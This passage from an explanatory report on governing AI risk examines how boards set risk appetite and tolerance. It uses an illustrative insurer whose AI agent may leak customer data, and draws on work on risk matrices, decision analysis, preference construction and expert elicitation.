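The travel company in ISACA's example translates its risk appetite into numerical limits and indicators. In its appetite statement, the company accepts a "moderate" level of risk from new technology if customers and efficiency benefit significantly. Its tolerance statement limits the chatbot's downtime to 0.5% of operating hours, in addition to the 1% limit on errors. Staff then monitor four indicators: customer satisfaction of at least 95%, at least 90% of inquiries resolved without a human, fewer than 1% misunderstood, and fewer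 than 10% passed to human staff.

The chain has two weaknesses. The word "moderate" doesn't imply 1% rather than 0.1% or 5%, so somebody chose the number on other grounds, which the example doesn't give. The appetite statement also promises the highest standards of data security, but none of the four indicators would detect a privacy breach. The last indicator could even make matters worse, because a chatbot that must pass fewer than 10% of its conversations to a person will answer some questions that a person should have handled.

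The British Government Security Group's *Working out the project's security risk appetite* has an example with the opposite problem. A fictional government department adopts a "minimal" appetite for security risk and derives from it a list of unacceptable outcomes for its online grants service. One is that an applicant can see another applicant's confidential information. This is much more specific about the harm than a general error rate, and a developer could design a test around it. But the list contains no frequencies, so it doesn't distinguish a remote risk from a common one. If testers find that the service shows someone the wrong file once in ten million visits, then on a strict reading of the list the service can never open.

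To be usable, a risk appetite statement must lead to a specific harm and a limit on it. The illustrative insurer might start with "minimal" for customer privacy, name the harm as sending one customer's medical history or address to another, and set the tolerance at one such disclosure in ten years. The word "minimal" contributes very little, and the directors could have reached the same limit without it.

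### Why organizations use this method anyway

A board can agree on a page of risk appetite statements in a few meetings, without risk models or specialist staff. Kolich (2025), in *IMHO*, an opinion piece for New Zealand's Institute of Directors, tells boards that they need no new process for AI and can update the statement they already have. Kolich adds that an organization may be making little use of AI only because its managers don't know whether the board would support it. A board can use its statement to give managers permission to use AI as well as to set limits.

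Directors also understand a verbal scale. The Government Finance Function warns that technical and quantitative language can put people off where risk management is still developing, and that they may be more comfortable talking about "informed and balanced decisions". A director who would refuse to name an acceptable number of leaks may be willing to choose between "cautious" and "open".

The method's greatest strength is that it assigns responsibility. CommBank's *Our approach to adopting AI* (2025) describes how this works at a large Australian bank. The bank classes AI as a material risk, and the board sets its appetite for every material risk once a year. The chief executive and the leadership team are accountable for managing AI risks. A separate AI Risk Committee challenges and advises on higher-risk uses, and a screening process identifies the systems that need extra review before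 anyone builds them. If an AI system harms a customer, the bank will know who was responsible for preventing it, even if nobody had agreed on how many such harms to accept.

It is less clear whether the method leads to better decisions. Gontarek (2019), who studied appetite statements in banks, noted that little is known about how directors understand and monitor risk. Tapestry Networks' *Enabling more effective risk appetite frameworks*, which drew on discussions among directors and executives of large banks in a governance network, found "an enduring lack of clarity" about what the frameworks were for.

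It is hard to say how many organizations have defined a risk appetite for AI, because recent surveys mostly measure related things. The closest figure comes from a survey reported in Corporate Compliance Insights' *News Roundup* (2026). In it, 57% of organizations had a formal AI governance policy and 46% already had AI agents in production, but only 22% had defined thresholds at which an agent's work must involve a human.

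A 2026 ISACA poll supports this. In *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, only 38% of respondents were confident that their board understood the risks of AI, and just 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding an AI system. The other 88% may have a stated limit but could have trouble enforcing it.

In June 2026 the FSB proposed 12 sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) reports that these practices give the board and senior management a pivotal role. The Cyber Risk Institute, a financial industry body, replied that firms still need a way to turn high-level principles into daily controls.

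### Where incidents enter

A workshop begins with a list of risks that people write from memory. Suppose the illustrative insurer holds its workshop two months after a competitor's agent exposed 40,000 customer files. The directors give customer privacy its own category and set it to "averse". The insurer's own agent might also tell customers they are covered when they are not, which could cost more people more money, but nobody mentions this because no newspaper has written about it. That risk ends up under "operations", where the level is "open". The method has no step for comparing the two harms.

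A board that works through a standard list of risk categories is less likely to leave out a risk that hasn't been in the news. The toolkit has nine categories, including fairness and whether people can contest an AI system's decisions, with questions under each. But a vivid incident can still sway the level of risk the board chooses within each category.

If directors react to AI incidents on the same schedule as the managers in the hurricane study, who held extra cash for up to 21 months, a board's first annual review of its risk appetite after an incident will always come before the reaction has worn off. The new wording then stays in force for at least a year and may well outlast the fear that produced it.

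After a shocking leak, "zero tolerance" is the easiest phrase for a board to agree on, because no director wants to be on record as accepting another. But even with full review, the insurer expects an occasional disclosure. Only switching off the agent would bring its disclosures to zero, and the employees who replaced it would sometimes send a letter to the wrong address. Staff therefore have to read "zero" as "very few", and each of them decides how many disclosures that allows.

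Zero tolerance does make sense as a rule about conduct. The insurer can forbid its engineers to connect the agent to medical files it doesn't need, because they can obey. For outcomes that nobody can fully prevent, the Government Finance Function has a useful test. An organization that leaves a risk outside its stated appetite and makes no urgent effort to reduce it should ask whether this reveals its real appetite.

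Publicity can also affect the scores. In the toolkit, teams rate the impact of each risk from 1 to 5 in several columns, including one for reputation that takes in media coverage. If a risk has several outcomes, they may use the highest score. A leak that embarrasses one person but gets severe coverage could then score 5, while errors that cost members of the public £50,000 but go unreported would score 4. Bad publicity does harm an organization, but if a team predicts coverage by thinking of the last big story, its score will depend on that story.

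### People read the same words differently

In 1951, American intelligence analysts described a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65%. When he later asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, although they had all agreed to the wording.

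Defining the words does not ensure that people read them as intended. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, gives its phrases fixed meanings, so that "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked people in 24 countries what such phrases meant to them. Their answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought the answers closer to the official meanings.

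These studies tested words for probability, and words for appetite are probably more ambiguous. "Minimal" could describe how often a harm happens, how bad it is, or how little effort the organization will hold back in preventing it. One director may picture an embarrassing letter, and another a customer in physical danger. Both can vote for "minimal" and believe they agree. After an incident, both may picture the customer in danger, and the same word will then mean a stricter policy, although nobody voted for the change.

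### What a risk matrix hides

Many organizations compare a particular risk with their risk appetite using a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The color or score of each cell determines what managers should do. *Align with Organisational Risk Appetite*, from New Zealand's AI Forum, recommends a matrix or similar screening tool to check whether a use of AI fits the appetite.

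Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, analysed the mathematics of these grids. A single cell can contain very different risks. Take a cell for a 1 to 10% chance of losing $1 million to $10 million. The expected loss, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, lies between

0.01 × $1 million = $10,000 and 0.10 × $10 million = $1 million.

Two risks in this cell can differ by a factor of a hundred, but they have the same color, so managers will treat them alike. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

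Matrices can also rank risks in the wrong order. Teams using the toolkit give likelihood and impact a score from 1 to 5 each and multiply the two. Its bands for probability and financial loss allow results like these:

| Risk | Expected loss | Likelihood × impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 85% chance of losing £12,000 | £10,200 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
| 18% chance of losing £900,000 | £162,000 | 2 × 4 = 8 |
| 4% chance of losing £50 million | £2 million | 1 × 5 = 5 |

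The order is exactly backwards because the scores rise in equal steps from 1 to 5, while the losses they represent rise from thousands of pounds to millions. The top band also has no upper limit, so losses of £1.1 million and £50 million both score 5.

Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more severe risks are also the less likely ones. Suppose a matrix rates a risk "low" if its likelihood is below 50% and its severity is below $500,000, and "medium" if only one of the two is above its threshold. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 is "low", with an expected loss of $140,000. A 65% chance of losing $100,000 and a 10% chance of losing $650,000 are both "medium", although each has an expected loss of only $65,000. A manager who dealt with the medium risks first would start with the smaller ones. AI agents often have this pattern, with frequent small mistakes and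 rare serious ones.

The toolkit's bands are too wide to show whether the illustrative insurer is within its tolerance. If the directors accept an average of one serious disclosure every ten years, the chance of at least one in any year is about 10%. If tired reviewers let through an average of one every five years, the chance is about 18%. That rate is twice the limit, but both chances fall in the 5 to 20% band, which the toolkit calls "unlikely". The likelihood table also doesn't specify a period. Over five years, the higher rate gives a 63% chance of at least one disclosure, which counts as "likely" and doubles the score.

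A risk matrix can help sort a long list quickly, because it reliably separates harms that are both frequent and severe from harms that are neither. It is least reliable for rare, severe harms, where a board most needs to set a tolerance. A team that can place a risk in the band from 5 to 20% has already made a numerical estimate, so it gains little by replacing that range with a score of 2.

### Whether "risk appetite" makes sense at all

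Some critics object to the idea of a risk appetite itself, however carefully it is measured. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and colleagues made the underlying argument in *Acceptable Risk* (1981). They wrote that people, strictly speaking, accept options rather than risks, and that each option has benefits and costs as well as some risk. The insurer's directors might accept one disclosure in ten years from an agent that settles urgent medical claims in minutes, but refuse the same rate from an agent that only gives out opening hours. If so, they have no single appetite for disclosures that a workshop could discover.

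An overall "amount" of risk is also a questionable idea, because it assumes an organization can add up leaks, lawsuits and injuries. The Government Finance Function concedes that clear statements are easier to write when an organization can measure everything in the same unit, such as pounds.

*On the Meaning and Use of the Risk Appetite Concept* (Aven, 2013) takes a middle position in this dispute. Aven notes that some authors would prefer to drop the concept, but he argues that it has a role if it means an organization's willingness to take on risky activities in pursuit of what it values. He adds that the concept fits some definitions of risk better than others.

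Norman Marks, a writer on risk management, calls risk appetite a flawed concept but points out that many organizations are required to have one, so they need a sensible way to comply. A better reason to have one is that a company with hundreds of managers cannot bring every trade-off to its board, so the board has to give them limits in advance. In *The Case for AI Risk Appetite Reviews*, Petro uses examples from health care to argue that decisions about an AI system's accuracy seem technical but are really governance choices. If the board doesn't set limits, the engineers or the vendor will make those choices.

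The critics are right that an acceptable level of risk depends on what the organization gets in return, but the organization still needs limits, as the practitioners argue. A limit set in advance is reasonable as long as the benefits and alternatives stay roughly as they were when the board chose it, so the statement should record both. If the insurer writes down that it accepted one disclosure in ten years because the agent cut waiting times from two days to two minutes, a manager who later wants the same limit for a marketing agent can see that the reason doesn't apply.

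## Questions that ask for numbers and trade-offs

A board can agree on the word "minimal" without agreeing on a limit. Asking the directors for a number, or for what they would give up to reduce a risk, reveals their disagreements while they can still discuss them. There are four main things to ask for: the highest acceptable frequency of one harm, a curve that covers harms of different sizes, choices between gambles, and the amount the company would pay to reduce a risk.

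### The highest acceptable frequency

The simplest question is how often a defined harm may happen. For the illustrative insurer it might read:

> The agent answers 2 million messages a year and has cut waiting times from two days to two minutes. How many times in ten years, on average, would you accept it sending one customer's medical history or address to another?

An answer such as "once" is a tolerance that staff can compare directly with the risk estimate, and directors can give it without training in probability. Because the question mentions the shorter waiting times, directors judge the whole option rather than the risk alone.

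The words "on average" need explaining, because an agent that makes one serious disclosure every ten years on average has a 26% chance of making two or more in any particular ten years. A director who meant that a second disclosure within ten years should be unlikely, with at most a 5% chance, would need to specify an average of about one every 28 years.

The choice of unit can also change a director's answer. At the insurer's current volume, one disclosure in ten years is the same rate as one in 20 million messages, but the second sounds much safer, so a director might accept it after refusing the first. The two limits would no longer be equivalent if the insurer took on more customers. At 4 million messages a year, a limit per message would allow two disclosures in ten years, while a limit per year would still allow only one. The limit per message keeps the risk to each customer constant,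 and the limit per year keeps the total harm constant. Either is defensible, so the directors have to choose.

When directors are asked about a single harm and given nothing to compare it with, it is probably easy for a recent leak to sway their answer.

### Harms of different sizes

A single maximum frequency for disclosures can't sensibly cover both a fault that exposes one medical history and a fault that exposes 10,000. Risk analysts handle this with a loss-exceedance curve, which shows the yearly chance of losing at least any given amount. A frequency-fatality curve shows how often accidents kill at least a given number of people.

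Analysts usually draw these curves from estimates. To elicit a tolerance, a facilitator asks for the highest curve the directors would accept: "How often would you accept an incident that exposes at least one customer? At least 100? At least 10,000?" If the insurer's directors say once in 10 years, once in 1,000 years and once in 100,000 years, their answers form a line on which the acceptable frequency falls in proportion to the size of the incident. A steeper line would mean that they especially dislike large incidents.

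Each of these answers sounds strict, but an agent exactly on the line at every disclosure size up to 10,000 customers would expose about one customer a year on average. That is ten times what a limit of one single-customer disclosure in ten years would allow, and the directors are unlikely to notice this unless someone does the calculation for them.

A curve can also give perverse results as a pass-or-fail test. Suppose a second agent has only one kind of failure, which exposes 100 customers at once and happens once in 500 years. It exposes an average of 0.2 customers a year, a fifth as many as the first agent, but it fails the test because the directors allowed an incident of that size only once in 1,000 years. The exercise can show whether directors mind large incidents more than many small ones, but someone should check the total harm before turning the curve into a rule.

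Aviation uses a version with steps. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, sets a limit for each class of failure condition, meaning a dangerous state that one or more failures can put an aircraft in. The main steps in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) are:

| Class | Effect on passengers | Highest average probability per flight-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
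| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | About 1 in a billion |

Hardly anyone has an intuition about one in a billion, so the FAA's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024) also defines a failure condition this unlikely in words, as one that nobody expects to occur during the whole working life of all airplanes of a type. The two definitions roughly agree. If 1,000 aircraft of one type fly 60,000 hours each, a particular catastrophic condition has about a 6% chance of ever occurring.

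However, the limit applies to each condition separately. An aircraft type with 100 possible catastrophic conditions, all exactly at the limit, would have about six catastrophic accidents. The insurer would make the same mistake if it allowed one disclosure in ten years from mixed-up names, another from faulty attachments, and so on, so its tolerance has to cover all the causes together.

In addition to its numerical guidelines, the FAA requires that no single failure, however improbable, can lead to a catastrophic condition. It says that a design within the guidelines has provided "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" that it complies. A rule about single failures is attractive for AI systems because staff can check it without estimating how often a very rare event happens. The insurer could require that no single mistake by the agent can send a medical history to a stranger, which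 would mean adding a separate check of the recipient's identity.

### Choices between gambles

When the harm is a loss of money, decision analysts can work out how cautious a company is from the gambles it would accept. SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) describes a quick way to do this, in which the facilitator finds the largest amount, R, at which the company would take an even chance of gaining R or losing half of R. If the insurer's directors would risk losing $10 million for an equal chance of gaining $20 million, but would refuse anything larger, their R is about $20 million.

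Decision analysts call R the company's "risk tolerance", which is confusing because it isn't a maximum. It describes how steeply the company's dislike of a loss rises with the size of the loss. The usual formula, which Bickel (2006), in *Some Determinants of Corporate Risk Aversion*, also uses, gives a gain or loss of *x* the utility

u(*x*) = −exp(−*x*/R).

Utility is a score for how good an outcome is, and the company should prefer the option with the highest average score. From this formula one can calculate the certain loss that is exactly as bad as a chance *p* of losing an amount L:

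certain loss = R × ln(1 − *p* + *p* × exp(L/R)).

Suppose the insurer has a 1% chance of losing $50 million in a lawsuit over its agent. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50 million, or $0.5 million, but a cautious company would pay more than that to be rid of the risk. In millions of dollars:

- If R is 20, the certain loss is 20 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(2.5)) ≈ 2.1.
- If R is 10, the certain loss is 10 × ln(0.99 + 0.01 × exp(5)) ≈ 9.1.

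A major advantage of this method is that it separates beliefs from preferences. The 1% risk estimate comes from staff, while the directors' answers determine R. If an incident elsewhere gives staff good reason to raise their estimate to 2%, the certain loss for an R of $20 million rises to about $4.0 million, and nobody needs to question the directors again while they are frightened. The gambles also don't mention AI or leaks, so a recent incident is less likely to influence R.

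Directors who answered the quick question were thinking about losing $5 million or $10 million, but the formula extends their answer to a loss of $50 million. SmartOrg warns that the formula is normally adequate only when no outcome is much larger than R, and here the loss is 2.5 or 5 times R. The $9.1 million figure therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than on the directors' answers. When this much is at stake, SmartOrg advises looking directly at the probabilities and losses. A facilitator could ask the directors whether they would pay $9.1 million to remove a 1% chance of losing $50 million.

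Directors often don't need to know R precisely. If a safeguard that removes the whole risk costs $1 million, it is worth buying for any R below about $39 million. Directors who are sure they would refuse an even chance of gaining $39 million or losing $19.5 million can approve the safeguard.

### What executives say about gambles

Some analysts skip the interview and estimate R from a company's accounts. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, reports that when Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, interviewed top executives, he typically found that R was about one-sixth of the book value of the company's equity. Two of Howard's associates recommended using one-fifth of the equity's market value. By Howard's ratio, an insurer with $120 million in book equity would have an R of about $20 million.

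These ratios rest on thin evidence from three large oil and chemical companies in the 1970s, where R averaged 6.4% of sales, 124% of net income and 15.7% of equity. Bickel points out that the rules no longer give similar values, because share prices have risen far above book values. For ExxonMobil in 2005, one-sixth of book equity was $18.5 billion and one-fifth of market value was $70.4 billion. A third rule, a quarter of the exploration budget, was meant for exploration units and gave $241 million.

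It is also disputed whether a public company should be cautious on its own account at all. Shareholders who own many companies are barely affected by one company's bad luck, and Smith concludes that large corporations should be close to neutral toward all but the largest risks of this kind. Bickel calculated that the costs of financial distress could justify relatively little caution. So an R from interviews may partly reflect the executives' concern for their own jobs.

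The best account of how executives handle such questions is a 1968 study by Carl Spetzler, which Howard and Matheson reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). Spetzler interviewed 36 executives of a company with about $2 billion in annual sales. He asked each of them how likely success would have to be for them to recommend each of 40 hypothetical investments.

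The executives' answers varied widely, although they had worked together for years. One investment would either gain $30 million or lose $25 million, so a chance of success of about 45% was enough to break even on average. Some executives wanted as much as 95%. The order of the questions also mattered, because many executives became less cautious about smaller gains and losses after considering very large ones. Some thought their first few answers were worthless because they were still learning how to respond.

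Spetzler also noted that many people cannot tell a probability of 1% from one of 2%. The insurer with an R of $20 million would pay $2.1 million at 1% and $4.0 million at 2%. He got better answers with a disc that was partly green and partly red. The executives imagined someone throwing a dart at the disc as it spun, where hitting green meant success. Some changed their answers considerably once they could see the probability, and others couldn't have answered without the disc.

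### Gambles with other people's safety

R measures how much a company minds losing money, so it can't settle how much harm to outsiders is acceptable. In the insurer's calculation, a leaked medical history counts only as fines, legal costs and lost business. If the customer never finds out where the leak came from, it may cost the company nothing.

In a 1980 paper in Howard and Matheson's collection, Howard extends the method to risks of death. One question is whether you would swallow a pill with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing you painlessly in return for $1,000. Someone who is just willing to do so values small risks to their own life at $10 million per death. But Howard insists that only the person at risk, or an agent they have appointed, may ethically use such methods. Anyone else who imposes a large risk without consent is, in Howard's view, committing something like assault. Howard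 proposes that society should limit the risk one person may impose on another, and that anyone who wants to exceed the limit should have to prove they have insurance that would compensate the victims.

One can reject Howard's strict view of consent and still accept that the directors' willingness to take risks is no guide to their customers'. The insurer can partly solve this by telling customers the rate of disclosures and letting them choose between the agent and a slower human service. Customers who then choose the agent have accepted the risk themselves, which the directors cannot do for them. This doesn't work for people who never deal with the company, such as a relative whose illness appears in a customer's file. Regulators set the limits in aviation and nuclear power partly because the people at risk take no part in the companies' decisions.

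### What a safeguard is worth

A trade-off question makes the directors weigh a reduction in risk against what it costs. Suppose a reviewer needs one minute for each of the insurer's 2 million replies and costs $30 an hour. Full review then costs about $1 million a year, and it prevents 1.98 of the 2 expected disclosures, or about $500,000 for each disclosure prevented. The facilitator could ask:

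> Would you pay $1 million a year to reduce serious disclosures from two a year to one every fifty years? Would you pay another $1 million for a second reviewer, who would reduce them to one every five thousand years?

The second reviewer would prevent only 0.0198 disclosures a year, at a cost of about $50 million per disclosure prevented. Directors who say yes to the first question and no to the second show that they value preventing a disclosure at between $500,000 and $50 million. Further questions can narrow that range.

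Because this question includes the cost, directors can't answer "zero" without saying what they would spend. It is also useful after an incident, when demand for a stricter limit is strong but nobody has mentioned what it would require. Its main defect is that it sets no upper limit on harm. If prevention is expensive enough, the company can go on harming people indefinitely and still say it made the right trade-off.

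The British nuclear industry combines a trade-off with its two fixed limits. Above a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, the operator must reduce the risk whatever it costs. Between that and 1 in a million, the operator must reduce it to "as low as reasonably practicable". British courts have taken this to mean that a company must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This moves the burden of proof to the operator from the safety staff, who would have to justify the spending in an ordinary cost-benefit calculation.

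The two figures don't replace judgment. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA Results*, part of the safety case for a British reactor design, describes meeting the stricter figure as support for the argument that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, so the company still has to make that argument.

The insurer could copy this structure. With full review, its agent makes 0.02 disclosures a year, well within a tolerance of one in ten years. Suppose that for $5,000 a year the engineers could halve the remaining disclosures by stopping the agent from opening medical files when a customer only asks about opening hours. This would prevent 0.01 disclosures a year at a cost of $500,000 per disclosure prevented, the same rate the insurer already pays through its reviewers. The British rule would require the insurer to make this change, which a tolerance alone would not, but the insurer could still turn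 down the second reviewer.

### How the format changes the answer

A large body of experiments shows that directors' answers about risk depend on which of these questions they are asked, which wouldn't happen if their preferences were settled.

Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews three decades of this work, including an experiment that he and Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Gamblers saw pairs of bets like this one, with chips worth 25 cents each:

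- an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips, and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24
- a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips, and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average. When the gamblers chose between them, about half took each bet. When they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 88% asked more for the second. Even among those who had chosen the first bet, 87% priced the second higher. Preferring one option when choosing and the other when pricing is called a preference reversal.

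Economists suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. Two economists, Grether and Plott, designed experiments to discredit the finding. They used real incentives and controlled for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Later experiments eliminated them, but only in markets where people made the same kind of choice repeatedly, saw the results and paid heavily for being inconsistent. A board that sets a tolerance once a year doesn't have that repetition, feedback or financial penalty.

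One explanation is that people give more weight to whatever is in the same units as their answer. Someone who has to name a price in dollars concentrates on the dollars to be won. Slovic and his colleagues tested this by replacing the money prizes with prizes such as restaurant dinners and cinema passes, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%. If directors behave the same way, they will think mostly about fines and lawsuits when they answer in dollars, and more about customers when they answer in disclosures per decade.

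Even two questions about the same trade-off can get opposite answers. In another experiment that Slovic describes, people chose between two road safety programs, and about 67% picked the one that saved more lives but cost more per life saved. Other groups saw the same programs with one figure missing, such as the cost, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the program that saved more lives. When choosing, people tend to go by the most important feature, which is easy to justify, whereas filling in a number forces them to decide how much money a life is worth.

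The insurer would therefore probably choose a stricter policy if asked "Should we have full review?" than if asked "What is the most we should pay for full review?" A leak in the news might widen the gap by making privacy the feature everyone notices first, although these experiments didn't test that.

People's answers can also depend very little on the size of a harm. Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked different groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The respondents seem to have based their answers on the thought of a dying bird. Directors who picture one frightened customer may likewise give the same maximum frequency for an incident that exposes ten customers as for one that exposes a thousand. A facilitator can check for this by asking about both.

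Arbitrary numbers affect the prices people will pay as well as factual estimates like those in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked business students whether they would pay the last two digits of their social security number, in dollars, for each of several products, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students whose digits were in the highest fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the lowest fifth. A facilitator who says "for example, once in ten years" or a consultant who opens the session with aviation's one in a billion may be setting the insurer's tolerance.

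Whatever their digits, each fifth of the students still offered more on average for the keyboard than for a trackball. The digits affected their ranking of the products much less than the dollar amounts they offered. If risk tolerances behave the same way, directors will be more reliable when they compare harms than when they set a limit with nothing to compare it to. A facilitator could therefore ask how many customers would have to be wrongly told they are covered for the harm to be as bad as one leaked medical history. This would also supply the comparison that the usual risk appetite workshop lacks.

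### What "eliciting" a tolerance can mean

Slovic concludes from the experiments that when people are asked about complex and unfamiliar options, they construct their preferences as they answer, using whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling preferences they already had.

Evidence from one company suggests that people who are used to setting policy can have fairly stable views about risk, at least when it comes to money. If they had no such views, there would be no tolerance for AI risk to elicit, and whoever worded the question would in effect choose the answer. When Spetzler interviewed the company's seven top executives again about six months later, their answers were quite consistent with their earlier ones, even though they had meanwhile read a report on how their colleagues had answered. Middle managers were much less consistent, and seemed to have moved toward the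 average in the report. These results don't show that executives' views on leaked medical histories would be as stable, since most directors have never had to weigh such leaks against anything else.

Slovic and two colleagues proposed instead that the people who ask the questions should see themselves as architects, "working to build a defensible expression of value", rather than as archaeologists uncovering something that was already there. Suppose an insurance director accepts one disclosure in ten years, but also says that the company should pay $50 million to prevent a single disclosure. With full review, the agent is already well within the first limit, but the second answer would justify hiring another reviewer for every message. Neither answer is the director's "real" tolerance, so the facilitator should point out the conflict and ask the director to resolve it and give a reason.

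This gives the facilitator a lot of power. Slovic cites the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who saw the same problem in medicine. A doctor who explains the options to a patient is helping to construct the patient's preference, and should do so consciously but without dominating. A risk officer who wants to keep the agent running, or to shut it down, is poorly suited to help a board in this way.

A constructed preference may also not last. Simon (2008) found evidence that people build preferences to serve the decision in front of them and are not bound by them in later decisions. A director who in March sincerely accepts one disclosure in ten years may therefore feel no commitment to that tolerance in October. That is a reason to treat a tolerance as a policy the board adopts, with written reasons, rather than as a measurement of how the directors feel. Timing also matters, because directors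 who first work out their tolerance in the week after a leak will base it largely on the leak and have no earlier answer to compare it with.

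## Running the elicitation and testing the answers

Once the questions are written, someone has to decide who will answer them, what those people will read first, and when they may talk to one another. Researchers have studied these choices mostly in cases where experts estimate facts that nobody can measure yet. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) reviews that evidence and expressly leaves out value judgments and preferences. Much of its advice makes sense for tolerances too, but the evidence doesn't carry over automatically, because no later event can show that a tolerance was wrong.

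### Choosing who answers

The illustrative insurer needs two groups, because estimates and tolerances call for different qualifications. Security and data staff, perhaps with an outsider or two, estimate how often the agent will disclose private data. Seniority is a poor guide to who will estimate well. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018), 76 people predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as starfish densities and water temperatures. Neither years of experience nor people's ratings of their own expertise predicted their accuracy. Groups of five to nine did as well as all 58 people who finished, and Hanea and colleagues report that the usual advice is to have four to ten.

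When eliciting a risk tolerance, whom the group represents matters more than its size. A small group is enough for estimates because individual errors partly cancel out when answers are averaged. But differences in values aren't errors, so averaging the answers of seven directors brings the result no closer to what customers would accept.

Four California utilities (SCE, PG&E, SoCalGas and SDG&E) surveyed other industries on their regulator's orders. Their *Joint Survey Report Regarding Risk Tolerance Approaches* (2026) begins by asking whose tolerance a stated limit represents and who is accepting the risk.

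The board has an obvious claim because it is accountable for the agent, can commit money to safeguards, and sees both the benefits and the harms of the service. But the utilities found that boards typically interpret safety standards in light of the company's long-term viability, which a few leaked medical histories would hardly threaten.

Customers would bear the harm, and they may know things about it that directors don't, such as what happens in a family when a diagnosis goes to the wrong relative. They also have little power to prevent it. Thompson's presentation on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's work, *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management*, describes groups that are highly vulnerable to AI risks and have little responsibility for them as "dependent on others".

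Customers are harder to involve than directors. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), speakers called for paying community representatives fairly and warned that organizations can exhaust them by consulting the same few repeatedly. Customers whose medical histories have leaked can best describe how bad a disclosure is, but their accounts are also vivid incidents that could sway the stated tolerance. The insurer should learn from these customers when it writes its descriptions of the harms, and randomly select the people who answer the questions.

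The facilitator can tell customers how much they pay for the safeguards through their premiums, since they might demand zero disclosures if they thought somebody else was paying. If the insurer has 500,000 customers, full review costs each of them about $2 a year, and a second reviewer would cost another $2. Many people could judge sensibly whether either is worth the money.

Some harms fall on people who never deal with the company. One speaker at the workshop suggested deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies, in which a cross-section of the public studies a question and discusses it before answering. These methods take a lot of effort for one insurer's AI agent, but they are reasonable for a developer whose model could harm people who have never used it.

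Regulators can act on behalf of all these groups, and the utilities describe them as "proxies for societal preferences". A regulator can set the same limit for every competitor, so that a careful company doesn't lose business to a careless one. It can also be stricter about risks that people haven't chosen, as the utilities found in the chemical industry. But regulators often let companies set the limit themselves. American agencies require chemical companies to assess their hazards but don't set one limit that covers them all. The utilities also have a financial interest in the answer, because it affects which safety costs they can recover from their customers.

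The insurer could reasonably treat any regulatory limit as a ceiling and have a customer panel answer the same questions as the board. Where the harm falls on customers, the stricter answer would become the limit unless the board publishes its reasons for choosing the looser one. The board can decide alone how much of the company's money to risk.

Hanea and colleagues advise that the facilitator and the analyst should have no stake in the outcome, although they know of no study that measures how much facilitators influence a group. The same standard is too strict for participants. In *Developing a reference protocol for expert elicitation in healthcare decision making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues point out that excluding everyone with an interest may exclude the people who know most. They recommend leaving out those with pronounced conflicts and making sure the rest hold different views.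 At the insurer, the manager whose bonus depends on the agent can supply facts but shouldn't vote on the limit.

### Defining the harms

To avoid the gaps in a list written from memory, the facilitator should prepare a fixed set of scenarios before the session and ask about every one of them, including harms that have never occurred. The insurer's set might look like this:

| Scenario | What the insurer knows of |
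| --- | --- |
| The agent sends one customer's medical history to another | Two cases at similar companies |
| A fault exposes 10,000 customer files at once | A larger leak at a competitor, with heavy press coverage |
| The agent tells 200 customers that they are covered for an operation when they aren't | A few single cases, none of them in the press |
| For a year, customers who write poor English get worse advice about their claims | Nobody has checked |
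| A criminal tricks the agent into sending claim payments to another account | No cases |
| The agent tells a customer with chest pain to wait for approval before going to hospital | No cases |

Hanea and colleagues cite advice that about 20 questions a day is reasonable, so there is time for three questions on each scenario. The facilitator could ask how often the harm could happen and still be acceptable, how much it is worth paying to prevent one case, and how the harm compares with a single leaked medical history.

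A severity scale can help the facilitator check whether the set is missing a whole class of harm. Thompson's scale has five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, for physical harm, financial loss and intangible harm. The levels are too wide to serve as tolerances, since the middle one covers 1 to 99 deaths.

The wording should be tested on people who won't take part, because misunderstandings can make answers differ more than any real disagreement would. In the reef study, one participant estimated a starfish density of 60, then realized the mistake during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true figure was 0.14. If one of the insurer's directors takes "a disclosure" to mean one exposed file and another takes it to mean one incident, their answers to the second scenario could differ by a factor of 10,000 even if they have no real disagreement.

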